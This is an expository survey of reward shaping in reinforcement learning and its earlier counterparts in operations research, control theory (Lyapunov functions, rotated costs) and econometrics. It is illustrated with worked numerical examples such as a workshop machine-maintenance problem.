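# Rediscoveries of control theory and economics in machine-learning reward research

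## Rewards, optimal control and what counts as a rediscovery

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores what a system has just done. Researchers study how to choose rewards, how to infer them from observed behaviour, and how to keep a system from collecting them in ways its designer did not intend. Several of their results already existed in control theory, operations research or economics. For example, the operations researcher Porteus (1975) gave a way to change the rewards in a decision problem without changing which decisions are best, in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) established such a transformation again for machine learning, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The online notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) discuss both papers and credit Porteus with the first formal description.

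### The common model

Both papers concern the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step ahead counts as 9 now. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

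The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who introduced dynamic programming in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

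Suppose a workshop owns one machine. Each day the foreman can run it gently, which earns 6 and never breaks it, or hard, which earns 10 but breaks it by morning half the time. A broken machine can only be repaired, which costs 4 and takes the day. Let γ be 0.9. If the foreman always runs the machine gently, a working machine is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = 60, and a broken one is worth −4 + 0.9 × 60 = 50. Running a working machine hard for one day and gently afterwards is worth 10 + 0.9 × (½ × 60 + ½ × 50) = 59.5. This is slightly less than 60, so the gentle policy satisfies the Bellman equation and is optimal.

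One can also find these values without guessing the policy, by starting with zero for both states and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. On the first pass, hard running looks better, with a value of 10 against 6. On the second pass, which also counts the next day, gentle running looks better, with 15 against 12.7. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the procedure works because each pass brings any two guesses closer together by at least the factor γ, so there is exactly one solution and every starting guess leads to it.

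The discount factor is part of the problem and can change the answer. With γ = 0.5, the foreman should run the machine hard, for a value of 14.4 against 12. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A robot starts at position 0 on a line and must reach position 5, and each step from position x costs x + 1. Walking to the goal costs 15, while pushing against the wall at position 0 for ever costs 1 per step, an infinite total. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless pushing costs 10 and the walk about 11.4, so the optimal choice is to keep pushing and never reach the goal. Georgiev and colleagues accept discounting in unpredictable settings such as financial markets but object to it in robotics, where costs stand for time or energy.

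### Who uses the model, and for what

This history mostly concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy by trial and error. The designer supplies the reward and often adjusts it until the system behaves as intended.

Control theorists design feedback rules for aircraft, motors, chemical plants and other physical systems. They usually write a cost to minimise, often one that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In the standard linear-quadratic problem, the cost at each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa, where s is the distance from the target, a is the control applied, and the designer picks the matrices Q and R to trade accuracy against effort. But many control theorists put stability before optimality. A system is stable if it stays near its target or returns to it. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning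 and Control*, trace the different habits of the two fields to where each does its work. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a million failures do little harm, and its researchers judge a method by its benchmark scores. Control engineers were responsible for real plants and came to expect a proof of stability. Because of these different habits, the two fields, which both grew out of dynamic programming, could prove closely related results for unrelated reasons.

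Structural econometricians estimate other people's rewards, which they call utility. From data on people choosing jobs, cars or machine repairs, they estimate the preferences and beliefs behind the choices. Economists want these estimates so they can predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust cite work on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how those owners would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could raise total car-tax revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions while leaving most citizens better off.

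The economics of incentives begins with two parties whose aims differ, such as a firm that wants sales and a salesman who wants pay but would rather not work hard. The firm cannot observe his effort, so it bases his wage on something it can measure, such as the month's orders. The wage resembles a designer's reward, since one party sets it to influence the other. But it is only part of what the salesman maximises, because he cares about avoiding effort too. The model also explicitly includes the firm's own objective, whereas an ordinary MDP has a single reward function and no separate term for what the designer really wanted.

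### A dictionary, and its limits

*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) lists the main translations between reinforcement learning and optimal control, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a similar list. Rawat and Rust supply most of the economists' terms.

| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control | Structural econometrics |
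|---|---|---|
| Agent | Controller | Decision maker |
| Action | Control | Choice |
| Reward | Negative stage cost | Utility in one period |
| Value function | Negative cost-to-go | Value function |
| Action value, or Q-function | Q-factor, with the sign reversed | Choice-specific value |
| Policy | Feedback law | Decision rule; as seen in data, the conditional choice probability (CCP) |
| Softmax | No standard counterpart | Multinomial logit |

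Softmax turns values into probabilities. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, softmax chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where a larger σ makes the choice more random. Economists derive the formula by supposing that the decision maker has private reasons that the analyst cannot see and that vary from day to day. If these reasons enter the foreman's values as shocks drawn from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1, and γ is again 0.9, the foreman runs the working machine gently on about 66% of days. Econometricians call that figure a CCP, and machine-learning researchers would call it a stochastic policy.

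Georgiev and colleagues prove that minimising a cost and maximising its negative as a reward give the same optimal policies, provided that the overall criterion is linear in the step-by-step costs. Total, discounted and average cost all meet this condition, as do their expected values.

Other conventions do more damage. Planners usually let the problem end at the goal, whereas a common formulation in reinforcement learning sends the system back to the start and has it try again, with a bonus for each arrival. Georgiev and colleagues show that the two versions share a best policy only when the bonus lies within a certain range. If it is too small, some cheap loop elsewhere beats going to the goal at all. Too large a bonus can favour a shorter but costlier route, because the system then collects more often. A control theorem may also rely on costs never falling below zero, and then it covers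 only some of the rewards that a machine-learning researcher might write down. (Economists, for their part, commonly use "policy" for a tax or a regulation.)

### Four kinds of match

Claims that one field has repeated another's work range from exact to fanciful, and it helps to ask what a reader could conclude from each.

Two results are the same theorem if the earlier proof still holds under the later paper's assumptions after each term is replaced by its counterpart in the dictionary and signs are reversed where needed. The reward transformation of 1975 and 1999 is the natural candidate, because *Reward Shaping* proves it for costs by a short induction that doesn't depend on the sign. If a later paper proves more than the earlier argument yields, only the overlap counts as the same theorem.

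Two models are the same if their versions can be matched one to one, with each matched pair predicting the same data. Showing this is a stronger finding than a shared theorem, because any result that depends only on what the matching preserves then holds for both models. The main example pairs dynamic discrete choice, the economists' method for modelling people who choose among finitely many actions over time, with inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning method for inferring a reward from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out to prove that they are the same model, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds one structural model behind both.

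That holds when the economic model has Gumbel shocks and the machine-learning model has a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. Rawat and Rust, who call the two "closely related", point out that the same formula has different interpretations. In the economic model, the foreman makes a definite choice every morning for reasons the observer cannot see, while in the machine-learning model he likes to randomise. Records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two models, so they are exactly equivalent for inferring rewards from such records, although someone who could see the foreman's private reasons could tell them apart.

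A weaker claim is that the same phenomenon occurs in both fields, but follows from different assumptions in each. To test this, one can write down each set of assumptions and check that it produces the behaviour on its own. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on exam results may neglect whatever the exam leaves out, and a program that learns from an incomplete score may do the same. The teacher has limited hours and dislikes some of the work, but neither need be true of the program. A warning about the teacher may therefore apply to the program too, but a formula for the best wage may not, because its derivation can depend on tiredness or fear of risk, so the remedy has to be derived again for the program.

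The remaining cases are resemblances that support no inference. *Reward Shaping* traces the idea behind its title to B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who in the 1930s built up complicated behaviour in animals by rewarding simple parts of it. The likeness gave engineers an idea and a name. But no theorem about MDPs implies that a pigeon will keep its old habits when the rewards change in the way the theorem allows, and experiments on pigeons are not evidence for or against the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), arguments from analogy generally give their conclusions some support, short of certainty. Such support requires a reason to think that the features two cases share govern the feature in question. Without one, an analogy can still suggest where to look, a use the encyclopedia calls heuristic.

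### Rediscovery, borrowing and extension

How closely two results match and whether the later authors knew of the earlier result are separate questions. A rediscovery happens when scientists unknowingly repeat a discovery that somebody else made years before, as the sociologist Merton (1963) described in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. If the authors knew the earlier work and cited it, they borrowed from it, and an identical theorem is unsurprising.

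Extension means adding something, and it can accompany either. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse to the transformation, proving that under certain conditions no other additive change to the rewards is safe. An extension can also increase scale. Rawat and Rust describe an application of inverse reinforcement learning to Google Maps with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, the largest published one they know of.

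Extension is the easiest of the three to establish, because one can compare the two papers directly. Ignorance is harder to establish, because an author who doesn't cite the earlier paper may never have heard of it, may have thought the result too familiar to need a source, or may have met the result in another form and not recognised it. Only a citation, a letter or a later acknowledgement can settle whether the author knew of the earlier work.

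Merton argued that rediscovery can be useful because publishing a finding does not ensure that people use it. Readers can miss it among everything else in print, and someone must then present it again. On that view, a theorem published in an operations research journal in 1975 may still have needed to be restated in the vocabulary of the people who were designing rewards.

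## Adding a potential difference to the reward

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected the reward on the part of each lap that went towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

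Machine-learning researchers call such extra rewards shaping. Ng and colleagues fixed the problem with the bicycle's bonus by also penalizing movement away from the goal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is normally higher in states closer to success. A step from s to s′ then earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the ordinary reward.

Take two states A and B with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, and let γ be 0.9. The step from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The step back comes one period later, so its reward is discounted to −9 and the round trip adds up to 0. If the designer gave the reward of 9 but left out the penalty for returning, moving back and forth between A and B forever would be worth about 47.

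### The theorem and its proof

By the shaping theorem, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward R of an MDP leaves its optimal policies unchanged for every bounded function Φ, whatever the transition probabilities.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). So the value of every policy from a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). This preserves the order of the policies and the gaps between their values, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

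If the task stops after finitely many steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and it may depend on what the policy did. The designer can avoid this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Adding a potential difference also works without discounting. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, judge policies by their average reward per step. The leftover potentials do not grow with the number of steps, so their contribution to the average shrinks to zero and no policy's average changes.

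If each state's potential is its optimal value, a foreman who considers only today's reward will choose correctly. In the workshop of the previous section, a working machine was worth 60 and a broken one 50. With these values as potentials, running the machine gently earns 6 + 0.9 × 60 − 60 = 0. Running it hard earns 10 + 0.9 × 55 − 60 = −0.5, since the expected potential next morning is 55. Repairing a broken machine earns 0. The designer would have to solve the problem first to know these potentials, but Ng and colleagues concluded that, in practice, a good potential is an estimate of the optimal value function.

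### The transformation as a way of computing

Porteus wanted to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that might be easier to solve, and to bound the optimal values before a calculation finished. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus called the device the "transformation method".

The workshop shows how changing the rewards can save work. Two passes of the Bellman equation, starting from zero, give estimates of 15 for a working machine and 5 for a broken one. Both are 45 too low. Each further pass removes a tenth of the error, so it would take 37 more to come within 1 of the right answer. Using the estimates as potentials instead changes the rewards to 4.5 for gentle running, 4 for hard running and 4.5 for repair. The foreman can earn 4.5 every day and never more, so both states are worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 in the new problem. Adding the potentials back gives the exact values,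 60 and 50.

The best new reward usually differs from state to state. But the smallest and largest of these best rewards, each divided by 1 − γ, still give a lower and an upper bound on how far the estimates are from the optimal values. Porteus developed improved bounds on the optimal values by solving a small linear program. With these bounds, one can stop a calculation early and discard actions that cannot be optimal.

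Porteus also altered the transition probabilities. The probabilities, each multiplied by γ, form a table with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. Every row sums to γ, and this sum limits how quickly errors shrink. One of the transformations subtracts each column's smallest entry from every entry in that column. In the workshop, the smallest entry in the column for a working machine is 0.45. Subtracting it leaves rows that sum to 0.45 and changes both values by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same. Errors now shrink by more than half on each pass.

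*Generalized Value Bounds and Column Reduction in Finite Markov Decision Problems*, published in 1980, showed that the subtraction tightens the bounds but does not speed up their eventual rate of convergence. This is because the part of the error that shrinks slowly is an amount common to all states, like the 45 above, and good bounds remove it even without the subtraction.

In *Reward Revision for Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, published ten years after Porteus's paper, White, Thomas and Scherer (1985) used the fact that many MDPs share the same optimal values. Their procedure builds and solves an MDP with simpler transitions, and periodically revises its rewards to compensate. For example, the simpler MDP could assume that hard running never breaks the machine if it also reduced the reward from 10 to 5.5. The action would still be worth 5.5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59.5. Calculating the 5.5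 requires the values 60 and 50, which aren't known at the start, so the procedure has to revise the rewards repeatedly. White and colleagues found that it could save considerable computing time when each action had only a few likely outcomes.

Reward revision is related to shaping but is a different theorem. It changes the transitions and keeps the optimal values, while shaping does the opposite. This also suggests why machine learning found the potential difference more useful than the other transformations. Subtracting columns or simplifying transitions requires the transition probabilities, which a learning program usually doesn't have. It can, however, compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the two states it has just visited.

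Operations researchers also used the potential difference by itself. According to the notes *Inventory management (revisted)*, Whittle applied the idea to inventories in 1982, possibly drawing on Porteus. Suppose a shop pays a fixed price for each unit it orders. With a suitable potential, the accounts look as if the shop returned its leftover stock for a full refund each night and bought all its stock for the day the next morning. The day's cost then depends only on the stock after the order arrives, so the shop can find the best stock level by solving a one-day problem, as long as it never starts a day with more than that level.

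Recent work has again used this transformation to simplify computation. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024) introduces algorithms that repeatedly transform the rewards, preserving each action's advantage (how far its value falls short of the best), until a nearly optimal policy is trivial to find. For MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, one of these algorithms improves on the best earlier guarantees for the number of samples needed.

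### The same result from linear programming

Operations researchers also solve MDPs by linear programming, and there the theorem takes only a few lines. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The value of the policy is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. The numbers x must balance, because the system cannot leave a state more often than it arrives there. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, then for every state s′

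Σ x(s′, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) x(s, a) = μ(s′)

The first sum is over actions, and the second is over all state-action pairs. The linear program maximizes total reward over all non-negative x that satisfy these flow constraints.

Now multiply the constraint for each state s′ by Φ(s′), add the constraints together and subtract the left-hand side of the result from the total reward. The coefficient of x(s, a) changes from r(s, a) to

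r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the expected shaped reward. The right-hand sides are constants, so the total has fallen by Σ μ(s′)Φ(s′) for every x that satisfies the constraints, and the best x is still the best. Shaping is thus a case of a general fact about linear programs, that adding multiples of the equality constraints to the objective cannot change the solution.

The derivation also shows that if every state has some chance of being the starting state, only a potential difference shifts the total by the same amount for all policies. But a designer who only wants the best policy to stay best can tolerate different shifts for the other policies.

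### What Ng, Harada and Russell added

Ng and colleagues proved a converse for designers who know nothing about the transition probabilities. If a bonus must leave the optimal policies alone in every MDP with the given states and actions, it has to be a potential difference. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, as utility theorists already knew, but that is not an addition.)

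The argument is roughly this. Suppose the discounted total of a bonus F is 1 higher along one endless path from a state than along another. Some MDP offers a choice between only these two paths, with ordinary rewards that make the other path better by ½. Adding F reverses the choice. To rule out all such reversals, F must have the same discounted total along every endless path from a given state. Call that total −Φ(s). It is the bonus for the first step plus the discounted total from the next state s′, so −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), and F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

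This explains why the bicycle's bonus could not have come from a potential: it added up to more for riding in a circle than for standing still. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of shaping to bonuses that were not potential differences, and they showed how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals completed. The converse and the diagnosis are useful to someone designing a reward, but someone who only wants to solve an MDP faster needs one transformation that works and has little reason to ask whether there are others.

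The converse depends heavily on the designer not knowing how likely each outcome is. In the workshop, raising the reward for hard running from 10 to 10.3 is harmless, because it raises the action's value only from 59.5 to 59.8 and leaves it the worse choice. This bonus is not a potential difference, since it narrows the gap between the two actions. But if hard running broke the machine 46% of the time instead of 50%, the same bonus would raise its value from 59.86 to 60.16 and make it the better choice. The designer can therefore add the bonus safely only if sure of the 50%.

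Ng and colleagues assumed that the designer knows nothing about where actions lead, so any action might lead from any state to any other. But someone training a robot to cross a room knows that it can't jump from one corner to another, even if they don't know where the obstacles are. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that potential differences remain the only safe additions under a much weaker condition. Whenever a state might lead to either of two next states, it must be possible, for all the designer knows, that one action leads to the first and a different action leads to the second. A grid with unknown walls meets this condition, so the converse covers many realistic tasks in which the designer has partial knowledge.

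Jenner and colleagues obtained this by treating a potential difference as a discounted version of the gradient in vector calculus. A force field that is a gradient does the same work along every path between two points, and a shaping bonus likewise pays the same along every path from a state. Their version of divergence, which subtracts the discounted flow into a state from the flow out of it, is the same operation as the left-hand side of the flow constraints. With it they pick out exactly one reward from each family whose members differ only by shaping. Researchers can then compare two reward functions without counting differences that have no effect on the best policy. (Such families also limit what anyone can infer about a reward from behaviour.)

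*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a task whose transitions the designer knows. They include every potential difference, but also other changes, such as the harmless 0.3.

### Does it speed up learning?

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but designers add shaping so that a program learns those policies sooner. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a square grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. They estimated that a program heading for the goal would get about 0.8 squares closer per step. They therefore set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that amount to see how a poorer estimate would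 do.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, Wiewiora (2011) showed that designers could get the same effect by changing the program's initial value estimates instead of the rewards. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values Q(s, a). After each step, the program moves the entry for the action it took some way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared a program that receives the shaping bonus with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. In the example with A and B, suppose the first program's table starts at zero and the ordinary reward is zero. On the step from A to B, the first program's error is 9 because it receives a bonus of 9. The second program's error is also 9 because its entries for B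 start at 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two programs always make identical corrections if they have the same experiences.

Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. A program that chooses by comparing actions, as nearly all do, therefore behaves the same way in both versions. Similarly, in planning, starting the Bellman passes from a guess Φ is equivalent to starting from zero with shaped rewards.

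So a potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora cited earlier results showing that when a program must find a goal and its starting values are too low, the search time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too high and the task is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the program keeps trying actions whose values are still too high. Wiewiora concluded that when values are stored in a table, it is simpler to set the starting values directly. He thought shaping might still be useful for continuous states, where a program has no separate entry for each state and may not be able to represent the desired starting values.

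Dai and Walter showed that the benefit of shaping is limited in one setting. They measured the difficulty of an MDP by how much reward a program must forgo, relative to the maximum possible at each step, to get from one state to another in the worst case. A lower figure gives a better guarantee on learning time for certain algorithms that explore systematically. In a large class of MDPs, shaping can change the figure by at most a factor of two. This limits how much shaping can improve the guarantee, but a program that explores less cleverly might gain more.

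The experimental results depend on the task. Jeon, Heim and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that earlier studies of grids and pole balancing had consistently found large gains in learning speed. They tested a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled leg joints had to run at a commanded speed. The robot received the basic rewards alone, the basic rewards plus direct bonuses for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical legs, or the basic rewards plus the same bonuses as potential differences. The researchers trained neural networks ten times in each case, using 4,096 simulated robots at a time. The potential differences sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses, which made them easier to tune.

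Jeon and colleagues also deliberately broke the theorem's condition. Their learning method used a discount factor of 0.99, but training became unstable when they put the same factor into the bonus, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. This equals the correct bonus plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so at every step the robot receives an extra 1% of the potential for being in a good posture. The extra term is a direct bonus of the kind the theorem's condition excludes, though it is very small.

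Engineers have also used shaping to shorten the horizon. Jeon and colleagues describe a method for learning directly on physical machines with a discount factor of zero, so that the program looks only one step ahead. They justify the method with Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability. In their main case study, balancing a pole on a cart, they took the potential from a value function computed in simulation. When that value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

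## Lyapunov functions and rotated costs in control theory

Control theorists also add differences between successive states to a cost, but they do it to prove that a system settles. Their basic tool is the Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It gives every state a number, much like an energy, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) restates the textbook theorem that a system starting close to its target stays close if this number never rises, and also converges to the target if the number falls at every step.

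Consider a system whose state is a single number x, with a target of 0. When the controller applies u, the next state is x′ = 2x + u. With u = 0, the state doubles at every step. The rule u = −1.5x halves the state at every step, so W(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. W is therefore a Lyapunov function for the system under that rule.

A control Lyapunov function is defined for a system whose control rule has not yet been chosen. From every state except the target, at least one control must lower the function. Here x² is a control Lyapunov function, since u = −2x brings any state to zero in one step. But if the motor can only apply controls between −3 and 3, it no longer is, because from x = 4 the next state x′ is at least 5 and no control lowers x². Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*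 that such functions are attractive because they reduce stability, which concerns the system's whole future, to a condition on one step.

### When the cost-to-go proves stability

Suppose the cost of each step is x² + u² and the engineer minimises the undiscounted total. The best rule is u = −1.62x, which gives x′ = 0.38x, and the total cost starting from x is V(x) = 4.24x². This cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function because, under the best rule, V(x) equals the cost ℓ of the current step plus V(x′). V therefore falls by ℓ at every step, and ℓ is positive everywhere except at the target.

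With a discount factor, V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′), which rearranges to

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ] / γ

With a discount factor γ, V falls only where (1 − γ)V(x) is less than ℓ. When γ = 0.2, the best rule in the example is u = −0.62x, and the state grows by 38% per step. This growth is optimal because discounting gives later costs little weight. The best rule stabilises this system only if γ is above 1/3.

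Westenbroek and colleagues show that the best policy stabilises the system if V(x) is at most C times the state-dependent part of the stage cost, for some C less than 1/(1 − γ). This condition is sufficient but conservative, because it ignores the cost of control. In the example, it guarantees stability only for γ above 0.75.

### Rotating an economic cost

Model predictive control plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies only the first control, and replans from the new state. In the economic version, the stage cost is an operating cost, such as lost profit, instead of a distance from a target. This cost may be lowest at a state where the system cannot stay, so the argument above fails.

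*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives the example of a company whose capital x returns 5x^0.34 after one period. The owner reinvests u of this and consumes the rest. The owner's utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the stage cost is minus the utility. The best amount of capital to hold permanently is about 2.23, which gives a utility of 1.47 per period. But from that level, the owner could get a utility of 1.88 for one period by reinvesting only the permitted minimum of 0.01.

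The remedy comes from a theory of stored energy that Jan Willems published in 1972. Willems gave each state a stored energy λ(x), the storage function, and called a system dissipative if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied during the step. For a control problem, let the supply be ℓ(x, u) − ℓ₀, where ℓ₀ is the cost per step at the best steady state. If the system also loses some energy whenever it is away from that state, then

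ℓ(x, u) − ℓ₀ + λ(x) − λ(x′) > 0

everywhere else, by a margin that grows with the distance. Control theorists call the left-hand side the rotated cost. According to Grüne, Willems had already used a cost as the supply in 1971, for linear systems with quadratic costs. Diehl, Amrit and Rawlings brought the idea to economic model predictive control in 2011 with what amounts to a linear storage function, and Angeli and colleagues showed in 2012 that it need not be linear.

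In the company example, the stored energy is capital valued at a fixed price, so λ(x) = 0.23x. The price is the marginal value of consumption at the steady state. Consuming nearly everything lowers the ordinary cost by 0.41 but uses up capital worth 0.51, so the rotated cost is about 0.10. The rotated cost is zero at the steady state and positive for every departure from it. The earlier argument therefore works again with the total future rotated cost as the Lyapunov function, because that total falls at each step by the current rotated cost.

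If the company has a fixed closing date, the owner should still hold about 2.23 in capital for most of the time and consume it at the end. Ramsey and von Neumann observed this pattern in economic models in the 1920s and 1930s, and economists later named it the turnpike property. Grüne derives it from dissipativity, given bounds on the storage function and the cost-to-go.

A storage function can be hard to find for a complicated plant. *Verification of Dissipativity and Evaluation of Storage Function in Economic Nonlinear MPC* (2021) uses Q-learning to fit one. The method also covers plants that run best in a repeating cycle. For these, *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026) constructs a Lyapunov function from a rotated cost whose sum over the best cycle is zero.

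### Rotation is shaping without a discount

To compare the rotated cost with shaping, write the reward as r = −ℓ and reverse the sign of the whole expression:

r(x, u) + λ(x′) − λ(x) + ℓ₀

The storage function λ takes the place of the potential Φ, and γ is 1. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) writes potential-based shaping in this undiscounted form for problems judged by average reward. The only other term is ℓ₀, which adds the same amount at every step. It cannot affect the choice of policy if all policies run for the same number of steps. (In a task that ends on success, it could, because a slower policy would collect it more often.)

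The proofs are also the same, since in both the differences in λ over N steps cancel except at the two ends. Designers of shaped rewards remove the remaining term at the final state by setting the potential there to zero, whereas *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024) adds λ to the cost of that state. The rotated and original problems then have the same best trajectories, and their total costs differ by λ(x₀) − Nℓ₀. For systems without randomness, the theorem that rotation preserves the best policy is therefore the shaping theorem at γ = 1.

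Control theorists later reached the discounted version too. In *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, Zanon and Gros (2021) use the modified cost ℓ(x, u) + λ(x) − γλ(x′). They state that it leaves the best policy unchanged and raises the cost-to-go by λ(x), and they credit this result to control papers from 2016 and 2020. With the signs reversed, this result is the theorem that Ng and colleagues published in 1999, restricted to deterministic systems.

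### What the stability proof needs in addition

Any bounded potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but few storage functions can be used to prove stability. The company's owner could value capital at 0 or 1 instead of 0.23, and the best plan would be the same. But at a price of 0, consuming the capital has a lower rotated cost than the steady state, and at a price of 1, accumulating capital does, so neither price gives a Lyapunov function. The shaping theorem has no counterpart to the requirement that the steady state have the lowest rotated cost, so it matches only the first half of the control theorists' argument.

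It also follows that correct shaping cannot make an unstable optimal policy stable. In the example x′ = 2x + u with γ = 0.2, the state grows by 38% per step under the optimal policy, whatever potential the designer chooses. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a potential from the mechanical energy of a robot or vehicle and places the discount factor correctly. It presents the link to Lyapunov functions as a design heuristic and does not claim that the link proves stability. To make the control more economical, it adds a separate penalty on large actions, which does change the optimal policy.

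Discounting makes stability harder to prove because a storage function can make the discounted rotated cost positive even when the system is unstable. Zanon and Gros examined a linear system with two state variables, which the best policy stabilises only for γ above about 0.311, and found such a storage function below that value. They therefore also require the rotated cost to exceed (1 − γ) times the rotated cost-to-go at the next state, by a margin that grows with the distance from the target. When both conditions hold, V + λ is a Lyapunov function. At γ = 0.334, V + λ proves that their example system is stable, but V alone does not.

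### Leaving out the discount factor on purpose

Reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed Lyapunov functions soon after the shaping theorem appeared. An early case is Perkins and Barto's *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), which announces the borrowing in its title. Westenbroek and colleagues, who cite Ng and colleagues, put the function into the cost itself. They take a candidate control Lyapunov function W and charge the learner

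ℓ(x, u) + W(x′) − W(x)

at each step, while still discounting the sum by γ. This looks like shaping with Φ = −W, but the discount factor is missing from the difference. The added part splits into

[γW(x′) − W(x)] + (1 − γ)W(x′)

The bracket is a proper potential difference, so it cannot affect the best policy. The last term is an extra cost for ending the step far from the target, which can change the best policy. This term was only 1% of the potential in Jeon and colleagues' humanoid test, but Westenbroek and colleagues often set γ to 0, which makes it the full W(x′).

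In the example, a learner with γ = 0 and the ordinary cost applies no control, because control raises the current cost and lowers only later ones. The state then doubles at every step. A proper potential difference would not help, because with γ = 0 it reduces to −W(x), which the learner cannot influence. With the full difference W(x′) − W(x) and W = 4.24x², the learner applies u = −1.62x, which is the best undiscounted rule.

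This is no accident of the numbers. If W is the undiscounted cost-to-go, the Bellman equation implies that ℓ + W(x′) − W(x) is never negative and is zero only for the best undiscounted controls. A policy that pays zero at every step is best under any discount factor. The extra cost can thus undo the effect of discounting on the policy. (Zanon and Gros do the reverse: subtracting (1 − γ)V(x′) from the cost turns a discounted problem into an undiscounted one with the same best policies.)

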